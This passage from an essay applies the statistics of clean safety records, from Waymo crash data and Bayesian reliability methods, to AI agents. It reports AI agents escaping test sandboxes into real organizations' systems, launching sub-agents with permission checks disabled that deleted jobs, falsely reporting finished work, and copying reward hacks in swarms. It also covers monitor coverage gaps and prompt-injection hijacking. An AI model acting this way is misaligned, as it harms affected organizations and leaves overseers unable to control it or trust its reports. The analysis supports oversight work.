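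Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The benchmarks exclude freeways but don't account for differences in speed limit on the remaining roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so we can't tell how much this matters. The 82% is therefore best read as a result for the streets Waymo was using and the mix of software versions it ran there.

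The choice of benchmark could decide whether the invented robotaxi fleet can claim to be safer than human drivers. The fleet's upper bound is 3 injury crashes per million miles, which is below Waymo's benchmark of 3.77, so it could make that claim for those cities. RAND's benchmark is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million, and the fleet would need almost four times its mileage to meet it. RAND counted injured people on all roads nationwide, with no correction for unreported injuries, while Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets. Both numbers are correct, so an operator could make the same record pass or fail by switching between them.

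### The record on deaths

By June 2026, Waymo had also reported about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is only about 85% to 99%, because the human figure is so high. A group called Impact NYC claims that Waymo's rate of such crashes is higher than that of New York's for-hire cars. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because the for-hire fleet would need a rate about one-twentieth of the average driver's in Waymo's cities. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, also rejects the claim.

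In three of the five areas Waymo had no crash of this kind, and it lists the reduction in each as 100%. Some of these zeros are stronger evidence than others. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been expected to have about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, and the chance of having none would have been less than 0.01%. In Austin the expected number was 3.6, and the chance of none was 3%. In Atlanta, where the cars drove 8.6 million miles, it was only 1.9, so cars no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no crashes.

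Deaths are rarer still. Waymo does not publish them as a separate category, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Zipper reports that by about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, and that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million.

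Raifman's comparison counts deaths differently for Waymo and for human drivers. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics spread the death over the miles of both cars, while Raifman's method assigns all of it to Waymo's miles. Teoh and colleagues provide a better comparison. In the cities and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes in 127 million miles, so Waymo's two is slightly better than the human average.

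Neither comparison is strong evidence, because two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes at that point could have been anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to two and a half times it. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their 50 million miles, but cars as dangerous as the average human driver would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

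The evidence has improved somewhat now that Waymo has driven more than twice as many miles. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo counted about three serious or fatal crashes, so at most about three were fatal, leaving aside any for which it had no police report. If the number of fatal crashes is still two, the chance of having so few at the human rate is 6%, and if it is three, 15%. The evidence on deaths therefore favors Waymo but falls short of the usual 95% standard.

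Deaths may not have fallen as much as serious injuries. If Waymo had also cut fatal crashes by 95%, it would have had only about a 4% chance of being in two or more. With a reduction of 82%, the two crashes would be unsurprising. Two crashes are only weak evidence, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from the injury figures.

Northeastern Global News (2025) quoted a skeptic who granted that Waymo's cars seemed no deadlier than human drivers but called it "a leap to say they're safer than humans." That is still about right for deaths, but it is now too cautious for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of the two kinds of driver will take around 2 billion miles. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but says that current data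 collection could not keep track of a large expansion. Other companies do not have to publish their mileage, and nobody can calculate their crash rates without it.

### Starting with some confidence

RAND's calculation uses no knowledge of a car from before its first mile. A Bayesian analysis can include what the developers already know. But when the data contain no incidents, a complete prior distribution largely determines the answer, as with the radiologists' contrast agent.

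Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require an assessor to state a target rate ε and a prior confidence θ that the car meets it. They also need a lower bound on the rate, since any car can fail mechanically, and they set it at one death per quadrillion miles. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.

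Suppose the claim is that the death rate is below p, which is higher than the target ε, and the car has driven n miles without a death. To be as pessimistic as possible, one makes the good case as hard to confirm as the stated beliefs permit. If the car meets its target, it only just meets it, with a rate of exactly ε. If it does not, its rate is just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. This leaves only two possible rates, and Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the claim is true:

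θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The numerator is the probability that the car is good and has a clean record. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the car is bad but still has a clean record.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers, so they set p to RAND's figure for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their target is a car 100 times safer than that. Someone who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim, a quarter of the mileage RAND calculated. Someone who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

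Expressed as odds, 95% confidence is 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and needs the record to multiply them by 2.1, while one who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171. Every 64 million death-free miles doubles the odds, so the first assessor needs slightly more than one doubling and the second needs more than seven. An assessor who starts at 50% would need 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts at 95% would need none.

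The 69 million miles therefore support a modest claim because the assessor began with 90% confidence in a much more ambitious one. An operator who quotes the 69 million has to explain where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. If the subsystem does not use machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. The starting confidence would then come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, specifically the fraction of them that proved free of dangerous faults after long use. Failure-free simulation could raise the figure further.

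There may be enough history to answer that question for a nuclear plant's shutdown system. It is much harder to answer for a driverless car, because stopping is not always safe and the subsystem can only respond to trouble that the car's sensors detect. A target 100 times safer than human drivers also looks unachievable for any car that other people can crash into. Waymo's fleet was in two fatal crashes within 127 million miles, and a fleet that met the target would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of that happening.

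A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. The requirement rises because a death changes which prior is most pessimistic. A car that meets its target may be so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, which makes a death strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the target. Strong prior confidence therefore helps the assessor while there are no deaths but becomes a severe disadvantage after one.

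No amount of death-free driving can support a claim beyond the target. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but has no opinion on whether it is 200 times safer. The car could be exactly 100 times safer, and the method has to allow for that however long the record grows. The mileage needed to support a claim below the target also increases without limit as the claim approaches 100 times safer. With the same 90% prior confidence, claiming that the car is 50 times safer takes about 6.9 billion death-free miles.

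This ceiling comes from the assessor's limited prior beliefs, not from the data. Under RAND's method, which has no such ceiling, 27.5 billion death-free miles would give 95% confidence that a car is 100 times safer. Zhao and colleagues note that if the assessor had further evidence for a better rate before the road test, the record could also support a stronger claim. They argue that an operator should not gain that extra confidence by accident, from the shape of a curve chosen for convenience.

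### From miles to agent runs

An AI agent can complete trials much faster than a car can, but any harm it causes can multiply just as fast when its operator lets it do more work. In the table below, an agent has completed a number of independent runs without destroying data and is about to start doing 100,000 runs a month.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per run | Incidents a month at that bound | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
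|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5% |

Ladkin lists these same numbers of trials for the four levels of IEC 61508 when a safety function acts only on demand. An agent with 30 clean runs has the statistical support required for the lowest level, which allows one failure in ten demands. That failure rate may be tolerable for a backup device that acts once a year, but it would be catastrophic for an agent that acts every few seconds.

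The hypothetical coding agent has 1,000 clean runs, so the upper bound on its incident rate is 0.3% per run. At 1,000 runs a month, that bound allows an average of three incidents a month. At 100,000 runs a month, it allows 300, even if the agent and the evidence are unchanged. In general, after n clean runs, the upper bound for an agent doing N runs a month is an average of 3N/n incidents a month.

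Three hundred a month is the highest average consistent with the record, but the true figure may well be zero or one. To show with 95% confidence that the average is below one a month, the company would need 300,000 clean runs, 300 times as many as it has.

Prior confidence can help here, as it does with cars, and the numbers are more manageable. Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and its target was 1 in 10,000. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, if the company was 90% confident beforehand that the agent met the target, 1,000 clean runs would make it 96% confident in the claim. Starting from 50%, it would reach 71%, and from 10%, only 21%. A permission system that blocks destructive commands might justify the 90%, since engineers can test it separately from the language model. Even then, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 incidents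 a month at the new volume.

The higher volume would at least reveal a bad agent quickly. At 100,000 runs a month, the agent would match the number of runs in its record in about seven hours. If its true rate were 0.3%, the first loss of data would come after two and a half hours on average, and the chance of getting through the first day without a loss would be about 1 in 20,000. Three clean months at that volume would provide the 300,000 runs, but the company would be exposing its customers' data to the agent at full volume during those months.

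## Incidents that happen but are not seen or reported

The calculations so far assume that every incident is recorded. That requires someone to notice each incident and enter it in the record that the operator will use for the decision. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent deletes some customers' addresses. The company may not find out until its letters stop arriving. The engineer who then restores the addresses from a backup may regard this as routine maintenance and never mention it to whoever is counting incidents.

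### Adjusting the bound

The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that an incident is noticed and recorded. If people notice 40% of incidents and record a quarter of those, d is 10%.

An agent that has an incident with probability p on each run adds one to the record with probability p × d. The rule of three limits only this product. After n runs with an empty record, pd is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the bound on p itself is

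3/(nd)

With perfect detection, 3,000 runs without an observed incident put an upper bound of 0.1% on the incident rate. If only 10% of incidents are detected, the bound rises to 1%, the same as 300 runs would give with perfect detection. For an agent about to do 100,000 runs a month, that raises the bound from 100 incidents a month to 1,000.

An empty record can't show the detection rate, d, because the chance of getting one depends only on d multiplied by the incident rate, p. An agent that destroys data once in 10,000 runs and always gets caught is as likely to produce a clean record of any length as one that does so once in 100 runs and gets caught 1% of the time. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to have either agent should still think so after 10,000 clean runs.

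Even a slight suspicion that detection has failed altogether limits how much a clean record can raise confidence in an agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the alarm is disconnected. A terrible agent then has at least a 5% chance of a clean record, however many runs it does, while a perfect agent has a 100% chance. A clean record can therefore multiply the odds that the agent is perfect rather than terrible by at most 20. Someone who started out 10% confident that the agent was perfect could never get past 69%.

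Slow detection has a similar effect. If the agent did 100 runs a week for ten weeks, and it takes six weeks to notice a bad edit, only bad edits from the first 400 runs would have been noticed by now. The bound is then 0.75% instead of 0.3%.

### Crash reports in the United States

Waymo's correction for injury crashes not reported to the police amounts to setting d at 0.68 for human drivers. For driverless cars, the main public record is the set of reports that companies must file under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order 2021-01. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

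Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* lists the main triggers for reporting a crash under NHTSA's order. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and somebody died, somebody went to the hospital, or the crash involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. The 30-second window means a company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control to a human right before the impact. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA announced in 2025 that it would propose a permanent rule.

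The third amendment to the order took effect on June 16, 2025. It kept the basic structure but significantly eased some of the duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The repair-shop association ASA told its members that companies no longer have to report automated-vehicle crashes that involve less than $1,000 in damage.

Exempting crashes that cost less than $1,000 from reporting matters little to someone counting injuries, but it can mislead anyone who uses minor crashes as a leading indicator. Suppose a fleet reported 15 minor crashes in a year under the old rules, ten of which cost less than $1,000. With the same driving under the new rules, it would report five, and the two-thirds drop could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

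Outsiders also see less than NHTSA does. Companies may ask the agency to withhold three things as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without those details, a reader can count the crashes but can't tell whether the software involved is still in use or whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for. The IIHS researchers could judge which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported only because they could read the descriptions.

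NHTSA acknowledges that some reports got even the type of system wrong, listing automated driving systems as Level 2 systems or the reverse, and it is working with the companies on corrections. A company can also report a crash but omit the most serious part, as Cruise did in 2023 when it left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

According to a 2026 NHTSA filing, the deadline for a report runs from the company "receiving notice of the crash". If the company never hears about the cyclist who broke a wrist half a block away, the deadline never begins to run. For a crash that sets off airbags or brings an ambulance, d is probably close to 1, so the adjustment matters much more for claims about minor harm than for Waymo's record on serious injuries.

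### Agent failures that raise no alarm

An agent's mistakes are often harder to notice than a crash. Deleting a whole table usually breaks something right away, but a table with wrong prices still loads, and the error may surface weeks later in a customer's invoice. Copying data leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. And if an agent reports that it has finished a job when it hasn't, people have less reason to check.

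Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how long a break-in can go unnoticed. The company tests its Claude models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed. Anthropic found all three incidents about a day after it started looking.

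Before the review, Anthropic knew of no incidents of this kind in 141,006 runs. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 47,000 on their frequency. The actual frequency was at least 1 in 23,500, twice that bound, and presumably higher among runs with a working internet connection.

False reports of success are common enough that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real transcripts, made them one of its two categories of misbehavior. They may be getting rarer. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Rates in ordinary work may differ from these test results. If a company's incident log relies on the agent's own summaries, switching models can change d as well as p, so the company can't simply add the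 clean runs from before the switch to those from after it.

### How much agent activity anyone checks

AI companies use agents heavily in their own work, and some practice offline monitoring, in which a second model reads the transcripts afterwards to look for problems. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about theirs.

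Anthropic's figures are in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog rud.is, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors read. The last column below adds the 95% bound that 100,000 clean runs would support if the monitor caught every incident in the traffic it read and nobody noticed any of the others. For simplicity, the bound treats each sampled item as a whole run.

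| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads | Bound after 100,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent setups | All | 0.003% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 0.012% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 0.06% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 15% |

A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. Someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

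According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples whole runs at that rate, it has about a 1% chance of picking at least one of six bad runs.

The percentages also leave out anything that nobody logged. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody knew these agents existed until the deletion. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

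In another case, d was zero for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the risk report. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of whatever they would have flagged, so the absence of flags in those months was no evidence of safe use. The useful evidence came from a later review, in which a newer model went through the transcripts Anthropic had kept. It flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate safety tests, and the review found no evidence of concerning misuse.

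An incident can also go uncounted because reviewers dismiss the warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. The company also says it had generally reviewed its evaluations only afterwards, by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts. By the end of August it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and added a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to break out. The table therefore describes coverage before those changes.

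### What risk reports infer from quiet deployments

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was confident in this partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks "without major incidents".

METR's use of the quiet period is reasonable, because METR counts it as one consideration among many and a major public incident would be hard to miss. But a quiet period is stronger evidence against some of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered than against others. The routes include doing safety research slightly badly on purpose, hiding backdoors in code, and corrupting the training data of later models. If a model did any of these competently, the first few weeks would probably look the same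 as if it hadn't. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

The August risk report, as rud.is describes it, considers whether attackers could hijack an agent that has no biological-weapons filter, by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. It argues that if this worked reliably, criminals would already be hijacking ordinary agents on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody knows of a significant operation of that kind. The lack of known cases is some evidence, because large-scale theft of computing should show up in somebody's bills, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who needs to succeed only a few times.

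Anthropic also argues that its monitoring would probably have revealed serious misbehavior. The blogger thezvi questioned this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, saying that the company did not notice its own models hacking real organizations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Claude Fable 5.1 system card attributes this to increased uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures. According to rud.is, the company thinks its formal arguments probably still support the "very low" rating. The change makes sense even so, because finding that d was low in one place is a reason to doubt clean records elsewhere that depended on similar checks.

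### Incidents recorded without enough detail

A recorded incident can still mislead if the record is too vague. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a driverless car's next planned move or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed log shows which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one shows only that the monitor failed.

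The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference, with an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions. While there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, because the assessor needs the same number of decisions to reach 95% confidence with either log.

Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, and the assessor has evidence that even excellent monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake. Regaining 95% confidence then takes about 10 trillion more clean decisions with the detailed log, but only about a thousandth as many when the same method is applied to the coarse log. Without that evidence, an assessor using the detailed log would conclude that no number of clean decisions is enough.

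As with a single death in road testing, the failure is strong evidence against the monitor if a good one would almost never fail in that way. An assessor with only the coarse log doesn't know how the monitor failed, so they can't draw that conclusion. They therefore reach a more optimistic answer, despite trying to assume the worst throughout.

Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the answer for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest. After two failures, the possible mixes are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. Recording the types from the start would be better, but an operator has little statistical incentive to do so during a quiet period and may be unable to reconstruct them later. When the monitor brakes, for instance, someone has to use the car's saved data to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't. The paper does not model uncertain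 counts or events that nobody fully observed, so an assessor would have to allow for undetected failures separately.

### Measuring the detection probability

An operator can estimate d, the share of incidents that are recorded, by planting incidents and counting how many appear in the record. The coding agent's company could make 20 harmful edits to backed-up tables without warning the tables' maintainers. If 18 of the edits appear in the incident log, the estimate of d is 90%, and the upper bound on the incident rate after 1,000 runs with no recorded incidents rises only from 0.3% to 0.33%. If only two appear, the estimate of d is about 10% and the bound is 3%.

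Twenty edits make a small sample, so a careful company would use the lowest d that the result doesn't rule out. At 95% confidence, that is 72% after finding 18 and 1.8% after finding two, which gives bounds of 0.42% and 17%. (Combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence overall.)

To measure d, a planted incident has to go through the whole process, from monitoring to human review. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts then pass the later filters and reach a human. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of the traffic and flags 90% of the attacks it reads, and the filters pass on 20% of those flags. Then d, the share of attacks that reach a human, is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 4.5%, although the company could truthfully advertise a monitor that flags 90% of the attacks it reads. GovAI asks companies to publish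 both the share of output they monitor and the share of planted attacks that reach human review.

Planting incidents works only for the kinds that someone thinks of. Anthropic's staff probably would not have planted a break-in at a real company, because they believed the test environment had no internet connection.

Random audits don't require anyone to guess what might go wrong. The company could pick 300 of 3,000 runs at random and compare the database before and after each one. If the auditors would catch any damage and find none, the company gets a 1% bound on the incident rate without knowing how well anyone checked the other 2,700. If they find five incidents and only one was already in the log, the company can estimate d at 20%. But when incidents are rare, an audit will usually find none, and the company then can't use it to estimate d, so planted incidents are still useful.

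The audited runs have to be chosen at random, because reviewing only the runs that a monitor flagged would miss whatever the monitor missed. Comparing two imperfect detectors can mislead in the same way. GovAI notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor catches most incidents if employees catch only the obvious ones. Suppose ten of 100 incidents are obvious. If the employees and the monitor both catch only those ten, they agree perfectly even though d is 10%.

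## Trials that are not independent and harms of very unequal size

A complete record can still contain much less evidence than its length suggests. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but systems in real operation repeat the same tasks. A robotaxi may cross the same junction 5,000 times in a summer, and an agent may produce the same report from the same database every week. If the junction is easy, 5,000 safe crossings are weak evidence that the robotaxi will cross a different one safely.

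### Counting clusters as well as runs

Suppose a coding agent has done 10,000 runs without destroying data, 200 for each of 50 users. Runs for the same user involve the same database and similar tasks, so they tend to go well or badly together. Survey statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and they approximate the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information, as

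n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of trials per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. A ρ of 0 means that the trials are uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that all trials in a cluster have the same outcome. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 10,000 runs count as about 480 independent runs. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate rises from 0.03% to 0.6%.

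More runs for the same 50 users would barely increase the effective sample size. It would be 498 after 100,000 runs and can never exceed 500. Adding 50 new users with 200 runs each would double the current effective sample size to about 960.

The higher bound applies to users the agent has not worked for yet. If the company only wants to predict how the agent will do for the same 50 users on the same tasks, 0.03% is still about right, because the record comes directly from those users.

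In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to malicious instructions planted in the agents' work. The 6,560 runs were clustered in only 76 source tasks, so they calculated margins of error by resampling tasks instead of runs. They found that 68% of runs were unsafe. If every run had been safe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe runs would have been 0.05% counting runs and about 4% counting only tasks.

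The approximation is less reliable for rare events. It comes from a formula for how much an average varies, while a bound based on a clean record depends on the chance of seeing no incidents at all, and ρ does not settle that chance. For the 50 users, a ρ of 0.1 could arise in either of these ways:

- The agent is harmless for most users but destroys data in 10% of its runs for a few with unusual databases. Any such user would almost certainly have had an incident within 200 runs, so the record is in effect a test of 50 users. The bound is 0.58% per run.
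- Nine-tenths of incidents strike users at random, and the rest fall on a very rare kind of user for whom every run fails. The bound is then 0.033%, hardly worse than with independent runs.

The approximation's 0.6% is therefore close to the worst case for that ρ. But nobody can estimate ρ from a record with no incidents, which is the larger problem. A company could estimate it from more common events, such as commands that an engineer refuses, but data losses may cluster differently.

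### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor suspects that trials are dependent. The model has two unknowns, the overall chance x that a trial fails and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, outcomes come in streaks, and at λ = 1 the system either always succeeds or always fails. Such a system with x = 10% has a 90% chance of showing no failures, however many trials are run.

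Even a slight suspicion that test results come in streaks can make the upper bound on the failure rate useless. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor's target is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives a prior probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation between tests, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

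The reason is that a system that barely meets the target has only a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 tests. If the assessor was 70% confident in the target beforehand, this system has a weight of 0.7 × 0.37, or 26%. The streaky system with a 10% failure rate had a prior probability of 0.35% and a 90% chance of passing, so its weight is about 0.3%. That is roughly 1% of the total, which is all the doubt a 99% bound allows.

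More clean tests can lower confidence. Suppose the same assessor wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. By Salako and Zhao's formula, confidence in that claim rises from 70% to about 99% after 70,000 clean tests, then falls to 57% after 500,000 and below 1% after a million. A system that only just met its target would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests, so by then it is more likely that the tests were too easy or the checker was missing failures.

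This counterintuitive fall in confidence depends on the worst-case assumption that a good system is never better than its target. If the software might have no faults, confidence levels off instead. Salako and Zhao think fault-free software is possible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for a driverless car. Still, it makes sense to check the tests when a record is much cleaner than even a good system should produce.

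Surprisingly, one failure among many successes can help, because it rules out a system that always does the same thing. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after much more testing. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". This does not always happen, so they advise checking case by case.

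### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers reject this kind of calculation altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not corrode or wear out, so methods built for hardware give false confidence. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails the next time. Another program cannot handle February 29. Started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on February 29, 2020.

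Deterministic behavior need not be predictable, a distinction Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) draw in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. A program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but if nobody knows when that input will arrive, the failures are random for practical purposes.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because the assessor never sampled the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers the example of the counter, like that of operating systems, by requiring each trial to start with the memory cleared. Statistical testing has also worked in practice. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it eventually showed with high confidence that the software-based shutdown system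 at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, met its limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

The replies are right about the statistics, but their conditions are hard for most operators to meet. Anyone who simply applied the rule of three to the 35,040 hours would get a bound of one failure in about 12,000 hours, and the program would still fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that one copy can run for two hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials of one copy and one trial of each of a million copies. Ladkin is right if every trial starts afresh, but an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next, or a car's computer that runs for weeks without a restart, can fail in ways that would never appear in a million short runs.

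Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof and strict development standards, citing nearly 30 years of airline service in which such standards proved sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an appeal to this service record is also a statistical argument, though an informal one.

### One fault in every copy

A fleet of 1,000 cars meets far more situations than a single car, but if all the cars run the same software, they share its faults. Something that affects every car at once, such as a bad map update, can then cause 1,000 failures in an hour.

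Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data in any month. If the copies fail independently, an average of one company a month loses data, and the chance of a year without a loss is about 6 in a million. If a shared fault makes every copy fail at once, the average is still one loss a month, but the chance of a year without a loss is 98.8%.

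A year without incidents would therefore be strong evidence that independent failures are rare, but almost no evidence that shared failures are. If copies fail independently, the year provides 12,000 copy-months of trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.025% per copy per month. For a fault that hits all copies together, there have been only 12 monthly trials, so the upper bound is 22% a month.

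Backing up a program with different software helps less than it would if the two failed independently. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which people working independently wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Hatton later analyzed the same data and found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than a single version. A company that has one AI model check another's work should likewise expect some benefit, but a combined error rate higher than the product of the two models' error rates.

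### Agents that copy one another

AI agents that work together can also pass bad behavior to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that simply returns the answer the faulty test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the faulty test.

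In the largest of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for several rounds and could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Within four rounds of the first cheat, 30% were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

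Cheating neighbors were not assigned at random within the networks, so the gap between 44% and 2% might partly have other causes. But smaller experiments that controlled what each agent saw point the same way. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheats was not enough to stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

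An operator who tested these agents separately, or in a team where nobody had cheated yet, would have seen a fairly clean record. In teams of 256 with no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. Because whether other agents cheat depends so much on whether one agent starts, a day without cheating in a team of 256 may be closer to one independent trial than to 256.

The results have limits. The networks used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and all 3,055 of their agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

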